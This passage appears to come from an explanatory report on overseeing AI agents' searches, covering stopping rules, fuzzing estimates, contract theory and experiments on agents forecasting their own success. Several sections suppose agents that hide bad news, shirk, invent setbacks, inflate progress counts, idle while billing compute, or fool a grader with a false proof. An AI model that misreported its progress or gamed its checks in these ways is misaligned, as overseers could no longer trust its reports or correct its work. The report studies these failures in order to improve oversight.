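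In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran several Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript programs and compared the results with the findings of a conventional code scanner. Claude Opus 4.6, on its medium setting, matched the same 25 of the scanner's findings in all five runs. The overlap between any two runs would therefore suggest that it had missed nothing (25 × 25/25 = 25), but its average recall against the scanner was only 68%. It almost always missed places where the program failed to limit its use of resources, and repeating the search didn't help.

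Snyk sells the scanner whose findings served as the answer key, so the 68% measures agreement with one product. Every run of every Claude model reported a database vulnerability that the scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. An overseer would learn more from pairing an agent with a scanner than from running the agent twice.

Using models from different developers helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer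 87% of the time on average. These were multiple-choice tests, so they only suggest that models would also overlook the same things in a search.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, even though a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. In a search where anyone can check a find, only one model needs to succeed. Running many models can therefore be a good way to find a target even when it is a poor way to estimate how many remain.

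Human searchers have the same difficulty. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared such estimates with data from actual inspections and found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and all substantially underestimated the number of defects. Some defects are obvious to every inspector, so the overlap is large no matter how many others are hidden. An overseer can also cause the opposite error, an overestimate, by telling the second agent to look where the first did not. If the lists of 24 and 20 then shared only 4 papers, the formula would give a total of 120.

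None of this is visible in the estimate itself. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log, in a setting where the true number was known. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a third record of a different kind, the state in which the agents had left the system, raised this to 269 runs. (Theodoro had discarded another 23 runs as faulty.) In a separate simulation, modest dependence between the logs cut the share of intervals containing the true number to 19% but barely widened the intervals. An overseer therefore has to judge whether two searches are independent by examining how they work, before looking at their results.

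### The rule of three

Often the agent has found nothing, so there is no overlap to measure. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* failures and no successes, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. After 60 failed attempts at a proof, the upper limit on the success rate is about 5%.

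If the success rate were at the 5% limit, another 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing a proof. The 60 failures are therefore compatible with a hopeless search and also with one that would very probably succeed given twice as many attempts. To judge which is more likely, the overseer needs a prior, which could come from the same agent's record on similar problems.

The attempts also have to be independent. If an agent has tried only six ideas and written each one out ten times, its 60 failures provide little more evidence than six would, and the 95% limit rises from 5% to 39%. The limit also applies only to further attempts of the same kind, not to attempts by a stronger model or a human expert.

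### Fuzzing and the Good-Turing estimate

A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by generating inputs and running the software on them, often thousands of times a second. It can run for days without causing a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes judging a fuzzer's progress by methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Each input is like a captured insect, and each distinct path that an input takes through the tested software's code is like a species.

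The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken. To see why, imagine setting aside one past input at random. The probability that no other input took its path is *f*₁/*n*. The next input should be about as likely to take a new path.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of paths as roughly *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two inputs have taken. Böhme applied both formulas to a run of the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

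| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Time since last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths taken by one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

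New paths were about nine times rarer at 24 hours than at 12, but AFL's display would have made the fuzzer seem to be doing better. The display shows the time since the last new path, and at 24 hours the fuzzer happened to have found one half a minute earlier.

The estimated share of paths was less reliable. At 12 hours, AFL had found an estimated 78% of them. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had settled at 5,408. Measured against that total, AFL had already found 91% of the paths at 12 hours. An overseer who kept the fuzzer running because of the 78% estimate would have found fewer new paths than expected.

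A security team mainly wants to know the chance of a crash. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* distinguishes the discovery probability, the chance that the next input reveals anything new, from the residual risk, the chance that it reveals a new bug. A first crash would also be something new, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on the residual risk even when the fuzzer has found no bugs, but it is a loose one. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the chance of a crash below 3 in 63.6 million after 12 hours, about 150 times lower than the discovery probability. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether the fuzzer is still revealing enough about the program to be worth running.

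A tiny chance of a crash per input can still add up to a large risk. If that chance were as high as the rule of three allows, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer for another 12 hours would have a 95% chance of causing a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits its statistical assurances to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

AFL's inputs aren't independent either. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and makes further changes to them, so one lucky find can lead to many more. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that AFL would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it had executed 83.3%. Forecasts made after the first hour were accurate to within about a percentage point. All these figures cover only the inputs that AFL can produce from its starting files, so a bug that only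 other inputs can trigger doesn't count towards the risk.

Böhme's method could also be applied to repeated runs of a language-model agent, with each distinct bug report counted as a species. In the results of Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the same 25 findings in all five runs. None of them appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate for them is zero. That is probably right as a forecast of what a sixth run would add, but it isn't evidence that the code has no other bugs. The estimate is much higher for the models' remaining reports, which didn't match the scanner's findings. Of these 161 distinct reports, 80 came up in only one of the five runs, which implies that about 23% of such reports in the next run would be new. Many of these reports are probably false alarms, so an agent that invents bugs can seem to have many more left to find.

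### When to stop reading papers

Researchers who write systematic reviews try to find every study on a question. A database search may give them thousands of abstracts, which software can rank by likely relevance so that they read the most promising ones first. To avoid reading them all, researchers commonly stop after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) tested this rule on data from completed reviews, where the relevant papers were already known. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41% of the reading on average, but in 39% of cases it missed the target of finding 95% of the relevant papers.

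Repke and colleagues noticed that searches often go through long stretches without a relevant paper and then find a new group of them. They suspect that the ranking software gets stuck on one kind of paper for a while. A long stretch without a new find is therefore a poor reason to stop reading, just as it was a poor guide to AFL's progress.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen recommend drawing a random sample from the unread papers. Suppose an agent has found 95 relevant papers and has 1,000 left to read. If it has found fewer than 95% of the relevant papers, at least 6 of the unread ones must be relevant. The probability that a random sample of *n* papers misses all 6 is about (1 − *n*/1000)^6, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 393. If the agent reads 393 papers at random and none is relevant, it can report with 95% confidence that it has found at least 95% of the relevant papers.

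Let *N* be the number of unread papers when sampling begins, *K* the smallest number of relevant papers among them that would put the search below its target, and *k* the number of relevant papers in a random sample of *n*. The reviewer may stop when the probability of drawing *k* or fewer relevant papers, if *K* of the *N* were relevant, is below 5%. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement, gives this probability. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's trials, this rule missed the target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the reading. A variant that treats the most recently read papers as the random sample missed it in about 1% of cases and saved 17%.

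Repke and colleagues later compared 15 stopping methods in simulations based on 81 reviews. Only the Callaghan and Müller-Hansen test never stopped before reaching its target, but it required extra reading. With a 95% target, reviewers would on average have read about a third of the papers they could safely have skipped. Müller-Hansen is an author of both studies, though the later team has published its code.

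This test works much less well when a single paper can settle the question. Even if the agent has found 95% of the relevant papers, a missing one may be the one that matters. To be 95% confident that one particular paper isn't among 1,000 unread ones, the agent would have to read 950 of them. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen describe a milder form of this problem in a review with only 47 relevant papers. When the search had found 45 of them, the test still had to rule out the possibility that 3 of the 5,029 unread papers were relevant.

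More recent work looks for ways to stop earlier. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates the number of relevant papers still unseen with a formula from the same family as Chao1, and its cautious version stops only when the whole confidence interval meets the target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) replaces the target with a test of whether the evidence so far is enough for the decision the review is meant to inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also considers the cost of further reading and how much risk the decision-maker will accept.

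Those last two approaches make sense for a medical review that averages many studies, where one more small trial may change nothing. They suit an agent checking whether a conjecture is still open less well, because one paper can reverse the answer. The agent can still weigh costs, since an overseer about to pay for a month of proof search has more reason to read further down the list than one who is merely curious.

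No rule of this kind covers papers that the original database search missed. An agent that reports "no such paper" should therefore at least state what it searched, how many papers it left unread and why it stopped. Human reviewers often don't explain why they stopped. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had let software exclude papers unread, and 57 of them didn't say what stopping rule they used.

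### Predicting the distance to a proof

A proof search has no list of candidates to sample from, but a model can learn to estimate how many steps remain. George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do this for partly finished Lean proofs in *LeanProgress*. They ran an existing prover on a large collection of theorems, kept the shortest proof it found for each one, and labelled every intermediate position with the number of steps to the end. Most of the proofs were only one or two steps long, so they discarded nearly all of the short ones to make long proofs a larger share of the training data.

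The model predicted the exact number of remaining steps 75.8% of the time when given the earlier steps of the proof, and 62.5% of the time when given only the current position. Its average error was 3.15 steps. Since three-quarters of the predictions were exact, the rest must have been off by about 13 steps on average. A user who sees "4 steps remaining" can't tell whether that prediction is exact.

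George and colleagues also used the predictions to guide a search. The prover normally explores the positions it reached through the steps to which it assigned the highest probability. When the predicted distance made up a fifth of each position's score, the share of test theorems proved rose from 41.4% to 45.2%. When it made up the whole score, the share fell to 18.5%. So the predictions are of some use in choosing which position to try next, but they work much worse than the prover's probabilities when used alone.

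The model's estimates of how many steps remain are a poor guide to whether the search will succeed. Every position in its training data and accuracy test came from a finished proof, so it learned to estimate how many steps remain if a proof can be reached from the current position. Given a false statement, it would still produce a number, because it has no way to output "never". To make it predict success, its developers would also have to train it on failed searches, with labels such as "no proof after 500 steps".

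Closer to what an overseer needs is a learned value function, which scores how promising each position is. If its training includes failures as well as successes, the score can be an estimated probability of success. George and colleagues mention two earlier systems for Coq, another proof assistant. GamePad learned to evaluate positions in a proof, and QEDCartographer did so using reinforcement learning that accounted for how proofs branch into separate goals.

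If an agent reports only its best score, the report will be over-optimistic even when the value function is good. Suppose the agent has reached 100 positions, all of them hopeless, and the value function mistakenly rates 5% of hopeless positions as promising. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one position will look promising. The agent will explore that position and tell the overseer about it. Work on an open conjecture is also likely to lead to positions unlike any in the training data, where nobody knows how often the value function is wrong.

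Another approach is to estimate the size of the whole search tree, which contains every position the search could reach. In 1975 the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed following a random path from the top of the tree until it ends, multiplying the numbers of choices along the way to estimate how many positions each level contains, and then adding up the levels. If the path offers 3 choices, then 2, then 4, and then ends, the estimate is 1 + 3 + 6 + 24 = 34 positions. The average over many random paths approaches the true size of the tree, so a program that counts the positions it visits can estimate what share of the tree it has covered.

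The average can take a very long time to approach the tree's true size. For example, a tree might have two choices at each of its first ten levels, one that fails immediately and one that continues, with a million positions beyond the tenth level. A random path has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting that far. A hundred random paths would all fall short 91% of the time, and the resulting estimate would typically be about 20 positions. The solvers that got stuck in enormous fruitless regions were searching trees somewhat like this one.

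The size of a language-model prover's search tree also depends partly on the limits chosen for the search. A prover that considers 32 possible steps at each position and stops after 10 steps has about 10^15 sequences to explore, and raising either limit would make the tree larger. Covering 1% of that tree would mean exploring about 10^13 sequences, and it would still not show whether the other 99% contains a proof.

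### Counting unfinished lemmas

A report of "nine of ten lemmas done" is useful only if the lemmas are about equally hard. Two plans for proving the same theorem might each have ten lemmas that succeed or fail independently.

| | Chance for each of the first nine lemmas | Chance for the tenth | Chance of a full proof at the start | Chance after nine lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty | 67% | 67% | 1.8% | 67% |
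| One hard lemma | 99% | 2% | 1.8% | 2% |

Both agents start with the same chance of success and later send the same report. Finishing nine lemmas has made success likely under the first plan, but has only raised the chance from 1.8% to 2% under the second, because nearly all the difficulty is in the tenth lemma. An agent following the second plan could make its progress look even better by splitting the easy lemmas into 99 smaller ones and reporting that the proof was 99% complete.

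The second pattern may well be common, because splitting off routine lemmas is easier than dividing the hard part. An agent that proves the easy lemmas first will spend most of its time with a high count of proved lemmas. The last lemma may even be false, in which case proving the other nine doesn't bring the proof any closer.

An overseer can get a more useful report by asking the agent to start with the lemma it thinks is hardest, and to estimate its chance of proving each lemma before attempting it. Under the second plan, the agent would report at the outset that it had a 2% chance of proving one lemma. If it failed on that lemma, the overseer could stop the search before the agent attempted the other nine.

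## Why an agent might report falsely: contract theory

An agent may know that its search is going badly and gain by hiding it. Economists address this problem in contract theory, the study of how a principal should pay an agent whose work the principal can't fully observe. Here the principal is the overseer. Economists built the theory for people and firms, so it applies to AI agents only where its assumptions hold.

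*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) analyses a project whose intermediate progress only the agent can see. It cites a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates.

### A project with one breakthrough

In the simplest version, the project needs a single breakthrough. The overseer pays *c* per day and receives a value of Π if the breakthrough arrives. While the agent works, the breakthrough has a constant hazard rate λ. The agent can instead shirk by spending the overseer's money on itself, which gives it a private benefit of φ per day and no chance of a breakthrough. The overseer can see a breakthrough but not whether the agent is working, and can't fine the agent because the agent has no money. Both know that the project is feasible, so an overseer who could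 watch the agent would fund the project until it succeeded.

Suppose λ is 0.1 per day, Π is $100, *c* is $2 a day and φ is $1 a day. An agent that works for a day gives up $1 for a 10% chance of success, so the reward for success must be at least $10. Success also ends the project and the opportunity to shirk, so the overseer has to add $1 for each day left before the deadline. With these rewards and a deadline of *T* days, the agent expects to earn φ*T*, the same as it would get by shirking throughout.

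Each extra day before the deadline therefore costs the overseer another $1 in expected pay. If the project is still unfinished by then, which has probability e^(−λ*T*), the extra day is worth λΠ − *c*, or $8. The best deadline is the point at which 8e^(−0.1*T*) has fallen to 1:

*T*\* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − *c*)/φ) = 10 ln 8 ≈ 21 days

The agent then has an 87.5% chance of success. In the other 12.5% of cases, the overseer abandons a project that is still worth pursuing, because a later deadline would have required too much pay. If φ were only 10 cents a day, the best deadline would be 44 days and the chance of success about 99%.

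### Why a fixed deadline fails with two breakthroughs

Now suppose the project needs two breakthroughs in sequence, each arriving at rate λ. Only the agent sees the first breakthrough, and it can't prove it made one. An agent that has made neither with Δ days left will make both in time with probability 1 − e^(−λΔ)(1 + λΔ). For small Δ this is roughly (λΔ)²/2, so halving the time left halves the gain from shirking but cuts the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was.

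| Days left | Chance of both breakthroughs | Gain from shirking throughout | Reward at which working throughout pays as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | $20 | $34 |
| 10 | 26% | $10 | $38 |
| 5 | 9.0% | $5 | $55 |
| 1 | 0.47% | $1 | $214 |

With one day left, the reward would have to be more than twice what the project is worth. Green and Taylor prove that if the reward is capped, an agent that still has no breakthrough will give up before any fixed deadline.

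Suppose it would give up with five days left. The overseer could ask at that point whether the agent has made the first breakthrough, and fire it if it answers "no". But an agent without a breakthrough could answer "yes", shirk for five more days and collect $5, while answering "no" would get it nothing. Agents with and without a breakthrough would then all say "yes", so the overseer would learn nothing from asking.

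The overseer can remove the motive to lie by paying $5 for an honest "no" and then ending the project. An agent without a breakthrough no longer gains by saying "yes", and the overseer saves the $10 that five more days would have cost. An agent that has made the breakthrough has a 39% chance of finishing in five days, so it will still say "yes" if the reward for finishing is above about $13. The project is just as likely to succeed as before, because an agent without a breakthrough would have spent those five days shirking.

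Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, concluded that an overseer who wants early warning must reward agents for reporting bad news. They also found that if the overseer cancels projects in response to bad news, agents have less reason to work hard at the start, because the outcome depends less on that effort. They recommended that the overseer commit, if possible, to continuing some projects that look likely to lose money.

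### Soft deadlines and probation

Paying for "no" improves on a fixed deadline, but Green and Taylor found a better contract. With the figures above, it works as follows.

For the first 14 days, the agent doesn't have to report anything. If it finishes in that time, its reward depends only on the date. On day 14, the soft deadline, the overseer asks whether it has made the first breakthrough. If it says "yes", it gets a hard deadline 15.6 days later. If it says "no", it goes on probation, during which the overseer ends the project at random at a rate of 6.4% a day. If it reports a breakthrough while on probation, it gets the same 15.6 days to finish.

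Shirking is worth $1 a day to the agent. An agent without a breakthrough could say "yes" and shirk for 15.6 days, gaining $15.60. It would gain the same on average by shirking on probation, where a 6.4% daily risk of termination gives it an expected 15.6 days. The overseer sets the rewards so that working on probation is also worth $15.60, so the agent gains nothing by lying or shirking. An agent that has made the breakthrough expects to earn $25.60 by saying so. Each day it hid the breakthrough, it could gain $1 by shirking but would run a 6.4% risk of losing the $25.60, an average loss of $1.64.

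Probation is better for the overseer than paying for "no" because the agent keeps working. In this example, 61% of agents on probation make the first breakthrough before the overseer ends the project, and 80% of all projects succeed. The overseer can secretly pick a random end date in advance instead of drawing lots every day.

The overseer's expected profit is $16.30, compared with $60 if it could see whether the agent was working. If the agent couldn't see the first breakthrough either, the expected profit would be $15.10 by Green and Taylor's formula. Green and Taylor prove that the overseer always does better when the agent can see its progress and report it. In this example, though, the reports add only $1.20, because the overseer has to pay the agent so much to report honestly.

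Green and Taylor also show that the overseer gains by making reports take slightly more effort to file, for example by requiring paperwork. If filing a report takes 50 cents' worth of effort, a false "yes" is worth 50 cents less to the agent, so the overseer can extend the hard deadline by half a day without giving agents a reason to lie. True and false reports take the same effort, but the 41% of agents that finish before day 14 never have to file one. If reports take too much effort, the overseer loses more by compensating honest agents than it gains.

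The overseer also makes more profit if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, because the contract allows more time for the first. This is another reason for a proof agent to start with its hardest lemma, although making the first stage too hard reduces the overseer's profit.

Many searches also suffer setbacks, such as a lemma that turns out to be false. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies a project that is finished only after a fixed period without a setback. The agent can invent setbacks to explain why it has nothing to show, or shirk after a real one and report it late. The best contract again has a soft deadline. If a setback leaves too little time to finish, the overseer chooses at random between cancelling the project and granting enough time for a fresh attempt. Some projects therefore run far over schedule and still fail, even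 though the agent works hard and reports honestly.

This arrangement depends on the overseer keeping its word. When the result of the random draw is "cancel", the overseer would rather continue, because the project is still worth finishing. A human manager may continue anyway, but an overseer of AI agents could have a program make the draw and stop the search.

### When nobody knows whether success is possible

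Green and Taylor assume that everybody knows the project can succeed. That doesn't hold for an open conjecture, where a long search without success may mean that a proof can't be found. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study a project that may be good or bad and an agent whose effort and ability are both hidden. Success is possible only if the project is good and the agent works.

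Time without success is therefore evidence against the project only if the agent has been working. In the earlier proof search, 100 hours of work without success lowered the chance that a proof was within reach from 40% to 8.3%. If the agent idled instead, the chance is still 40%, but an overseer who trusts the agent will think it is 8.3%. The overseer can't detect the idling from the meter on the agent's computing time, which records that the agent ran for 100 hours but not whether it spent them on the proof.

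An agent that works and fails becomes more pessimistic, so it needs a larger bonus to continue. Halac and colleagues found that in the best bonus contract for a low-ability agent, the bonus for success rises until the project ends. They also found that the overseer usually stops low-ability agents too early. A more able agent shouldn't always get more time. More able agents are more likely to succeed if the project is good, but their failures are also stronger evidence that it isn't. Suppose two agents start with a 40% chance that a proof is within reach, and if it is, one would need 50 hours on average to find it and the other 200. At the start, the faster agent is more likely to succeed in the next ten hours. But after each has worked 200 hours without success, the faster agent's chance of succeeding in the next ten is 0.2%, against 1.0% for the slower one.

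The agent might also learn privately that a project is good. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a scientist who sees a promising microscope reading that only they can interpret. An overseer who knew about the reading could offer a smaller bonus, because the scientist would expect success sooner. The scientist therefore has a reason to hide the reading.

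Li's solution is to announce a schedule of bonuses that doesn't depend on reports. The bonuses rise during a research stage, then drop to a level at which only an agent with a promising finding will continue. Suppose a day's work costs the agent $1 and has a 10% chance of success if the project is good and 1% if it is bad. With a $10 bonus for success, an agent that knows the project is good expects to earn $1 a day, which just covers its cost, so it is willing to continue. An agent that thinks the project has a 30% chance of being good expects 37 cents a day and stops. The overseer learns what the agent knows from whether it continues, so the agent's pay doesn't have to depend on what it reports.

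The two models differ in what the agent gains from continuing. Green and Taylor's agent benefits from every day of funding, so it is tempted to claim progress it hasn't made. Li's agent finds work burdensome and gains nothing from being idle, so under certain conditions it has no reason to hide bad news.

### When the agent chooses what to report

So far the overseer has set the rules for reporting. In Senkov's *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022), the agent sets them, as a startup might when many investors want to fund it. The project again has two stages, this time with a fixed final deadline, and the agent wants the funding to last as long as possible. Before starting, the agent commits to a rule for what it will disclose and when, and it can't lie.

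If the project looks promising enough, the agent promises to report only that it has finished. It may even delay that report so that funding continues after the work is done. If the project looks weaker, the overseer won't fund it on those terms. The agent then adds an interim deadline, a date on which it will admit if it hasn't completed the first stage.

Suppose a project is worth $100, each stage is completed at a rate of 0.1 per day, and the final deadline is 30 days. If the project costs less than about $4.57 a day to run, the agent doesn't need to promise to report any bad news. Above about $4.87 a day, the overseer won't fund it even with full information. At $4.70 a day, an overseer who could see the agent's progress would stop on day 8 if the first stage was unfinished. The agent instead sets its interim deadline between days 19 and 20, the latest date the overseer will accept, which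 leaves the overseer with an expected profit of zero. In a later version of the paper, Senkov shows that the agent uses the same kinds of disclosure even if it receives part of the profit.

An agent can thus serve its own interests without saying anything false. An overseer who lets an AI agent decide when to send updates could face a similar problem, because a long silence may mean that nothing has happened or that the agent is withholding bad news.

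### What carries over to AI agents

The theory applies most directly to a company that sells the work of AI agents. A company paid for each search can secretly use a cheaper model, or let the model think for less time, and keep the savings. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models this choice when the overseer pays a share of the value of the output. It finds a threshold share at which the company switches from one model to another.

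The meaning of payment and shirking is less clear for the model itself. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay doesn't readily carry over to AI agents, because they lack the self-interest it relies on. It adds that their problem is often a lack of competence, not motivation. For example, if an agent wrongly reports that it read 300 files because it lost count, paying it for honesty won't fix the error.

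The nearest equivalent to payment is the reward a model receives in training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that a model has an incentive to do something only when training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. In this sense, a model can have an incentive to overstate its progress without wanting anything. A later section covers the evidence that training rewards apparent success.

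An agent can have this incentive even if it gets no private benefit from shirking. Suppose training gives an agent one point for a proof and nothing otherwise, and the agent loses nothing by running longer. After 100 fruitless hours, with an 8.3% chance that a proof is within reach, it can still expect up to 0.083 points if the search continues and none if it stops. Any report that persuades the overseer to continue therefore raises the agent's expected score, even if the overseer would lose money on the extra hours.

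A reward of 0.1 points for an honest "no" at the 100-hour mark would reverse this. The offer has to expire, or the agent could search until its budget ran out and then collect the reward. The reward also mustn't be too large. If the overseer offered 0.5 points at the start, when the chance of a proof was 40%, the agent would do best to say "no" without searching. This may be a practical risk, since Agarwal and colleagues saw near-universal abstention when they trained a coding model without a second model to audit it.

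Green and Taylor's overseer can calculate the right payment because it knows φ. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) assume that the designer doesn't know what an AI agent prefers. They also point out that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited. Green and Taylor's overseer sets an early deadline mainly to save on pay, so with free rewards it would have much less reason to stop a feasible project. But it would still have to work out how large the payment for "no" should be relative to the reward for success.

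The contract also leaves an agent without a breakthrough indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and economists assume that it will tell the truth. Training that rewarded both answers equally wouldn't favour either, so the overseer would have to reward an honest "no" slightly more. The reward for success depends on the overseer recognising it, so an agent that can fool its grader with a false proof can claim the whole reward without finishing.

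An overseer could instead describe the payments in the agent's instructions, but models differ in how closely they follow stated payoffs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model could keep a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost to uncover a danger to another agent and earn a share of the team's reward. With a cost of 0.10, uncovering the danger paid off only if the model's share was above 0.45. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 switched to uncovering the danger near that share. Claude Fable 5 uncovered it in 98% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it understood the payoffs perfectly. That choice was generous, and the experiment didn't involve progress reports, but the result shows that an overseer can't assume a model will respond to stated payments as the theory predicts.

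In one respect, AI agents are easier to oversee than Green and Taylor's contractor. The overseer has a transcript, and other people can verify some intermediate results. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one, and the same is true of a proved lemma or a crash that others can reproduce. If the first stage of a bug hunt is to produce such a crash, the overseer can set a firm deadline for it and stop the search if the agent misses it. The agent can't falsely report "yes", so the overseer doesn't need probation or a payment for reporting "no". The overseer still has to rely on the agent's word for a stage that nobody else can verify, such as having the key idea for a proof.

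## Experiments in which agents forecast their own success

The most direct way to learn what an agent expects is to ask for its probability of success and then compare that with the result. In most such experiments, the agent gets no more funding or reward for a high forecast than for a low one, so it lacks the motive to exaggerate that Green and Taylor's contractor has. The agents still predict far more successes than they achieve.

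### Before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes the code of a real software project and either passes or fails a set of tests. The changes average 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task description and the original code. Another read the record of the attempt at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. A third reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). None of them could see the test results.

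The table gives the average forecast at each point, with the AUROC in brackets. An AUROC of 0.50 is what guessing would achieve.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks solved** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
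| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

An overseer who always stated each model's true success rate would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the three models. The best scores from forecasts made before or after the work were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Large errors were also more common on failed attempts, where 62% of forecasts had put the chance of success at 70% or more, than on successful ones, where only 11% had put it below 30%.

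Forecasts fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. The decline did little to distinguish successes from failures, because the average forecasts for the two stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell more in successful attempts (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). At the three-quarter mark, Claude's forecasts averaged 17%, so an overseer who stopped every attempt with a forecast below 50% would have stopped most of the successful ones too. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

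For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished patch did, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the first forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The differences between forecasts and reviews are small for a sample of 100 tasks, however. GPT's AUROC had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, so neither result rules out guessing.

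### When the agent doing the work makes the forecast

Those forecasters read about another agent's attempt, though both agents ran on the same model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), the agent doing the work made the forecasts. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

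All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROC rose at first. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC dropped below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

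Confidence tended to rise in the Claude models doing the work and to fall in the separate Claude agents that read about it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it, which may explain the difference. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether this is the cause. In either case, an overseer who watched only whether the forecast rose or fell would have learned little about the outcome.

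Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine short programming jobs in a row, paying a notional $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. The model saw the result of each job it accepted before deciding on the next. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no money. Even the models that learned to refuse jobs remained overconfident. They improved mainly by accepting fewer jobs, and got only a little better at picking the ones they could do.

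This experiment also provides some evidence that the models' forecasts were sincere. Their choices were roughly those of a rational, somewhat cautious person who believed the stated probabilities. If the models had not believed their high forecasts, they should have turned down jobs they claimed they could do. The high forecasts therefore look more like miscalibration than lying, at least on short tasks with explicit payoffs.

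### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried a second, adversarial kind of review, in which the reviewer had to search for bugs in the patch before estimating its chance of success. One patch, which ultimately failed, was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier in its search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

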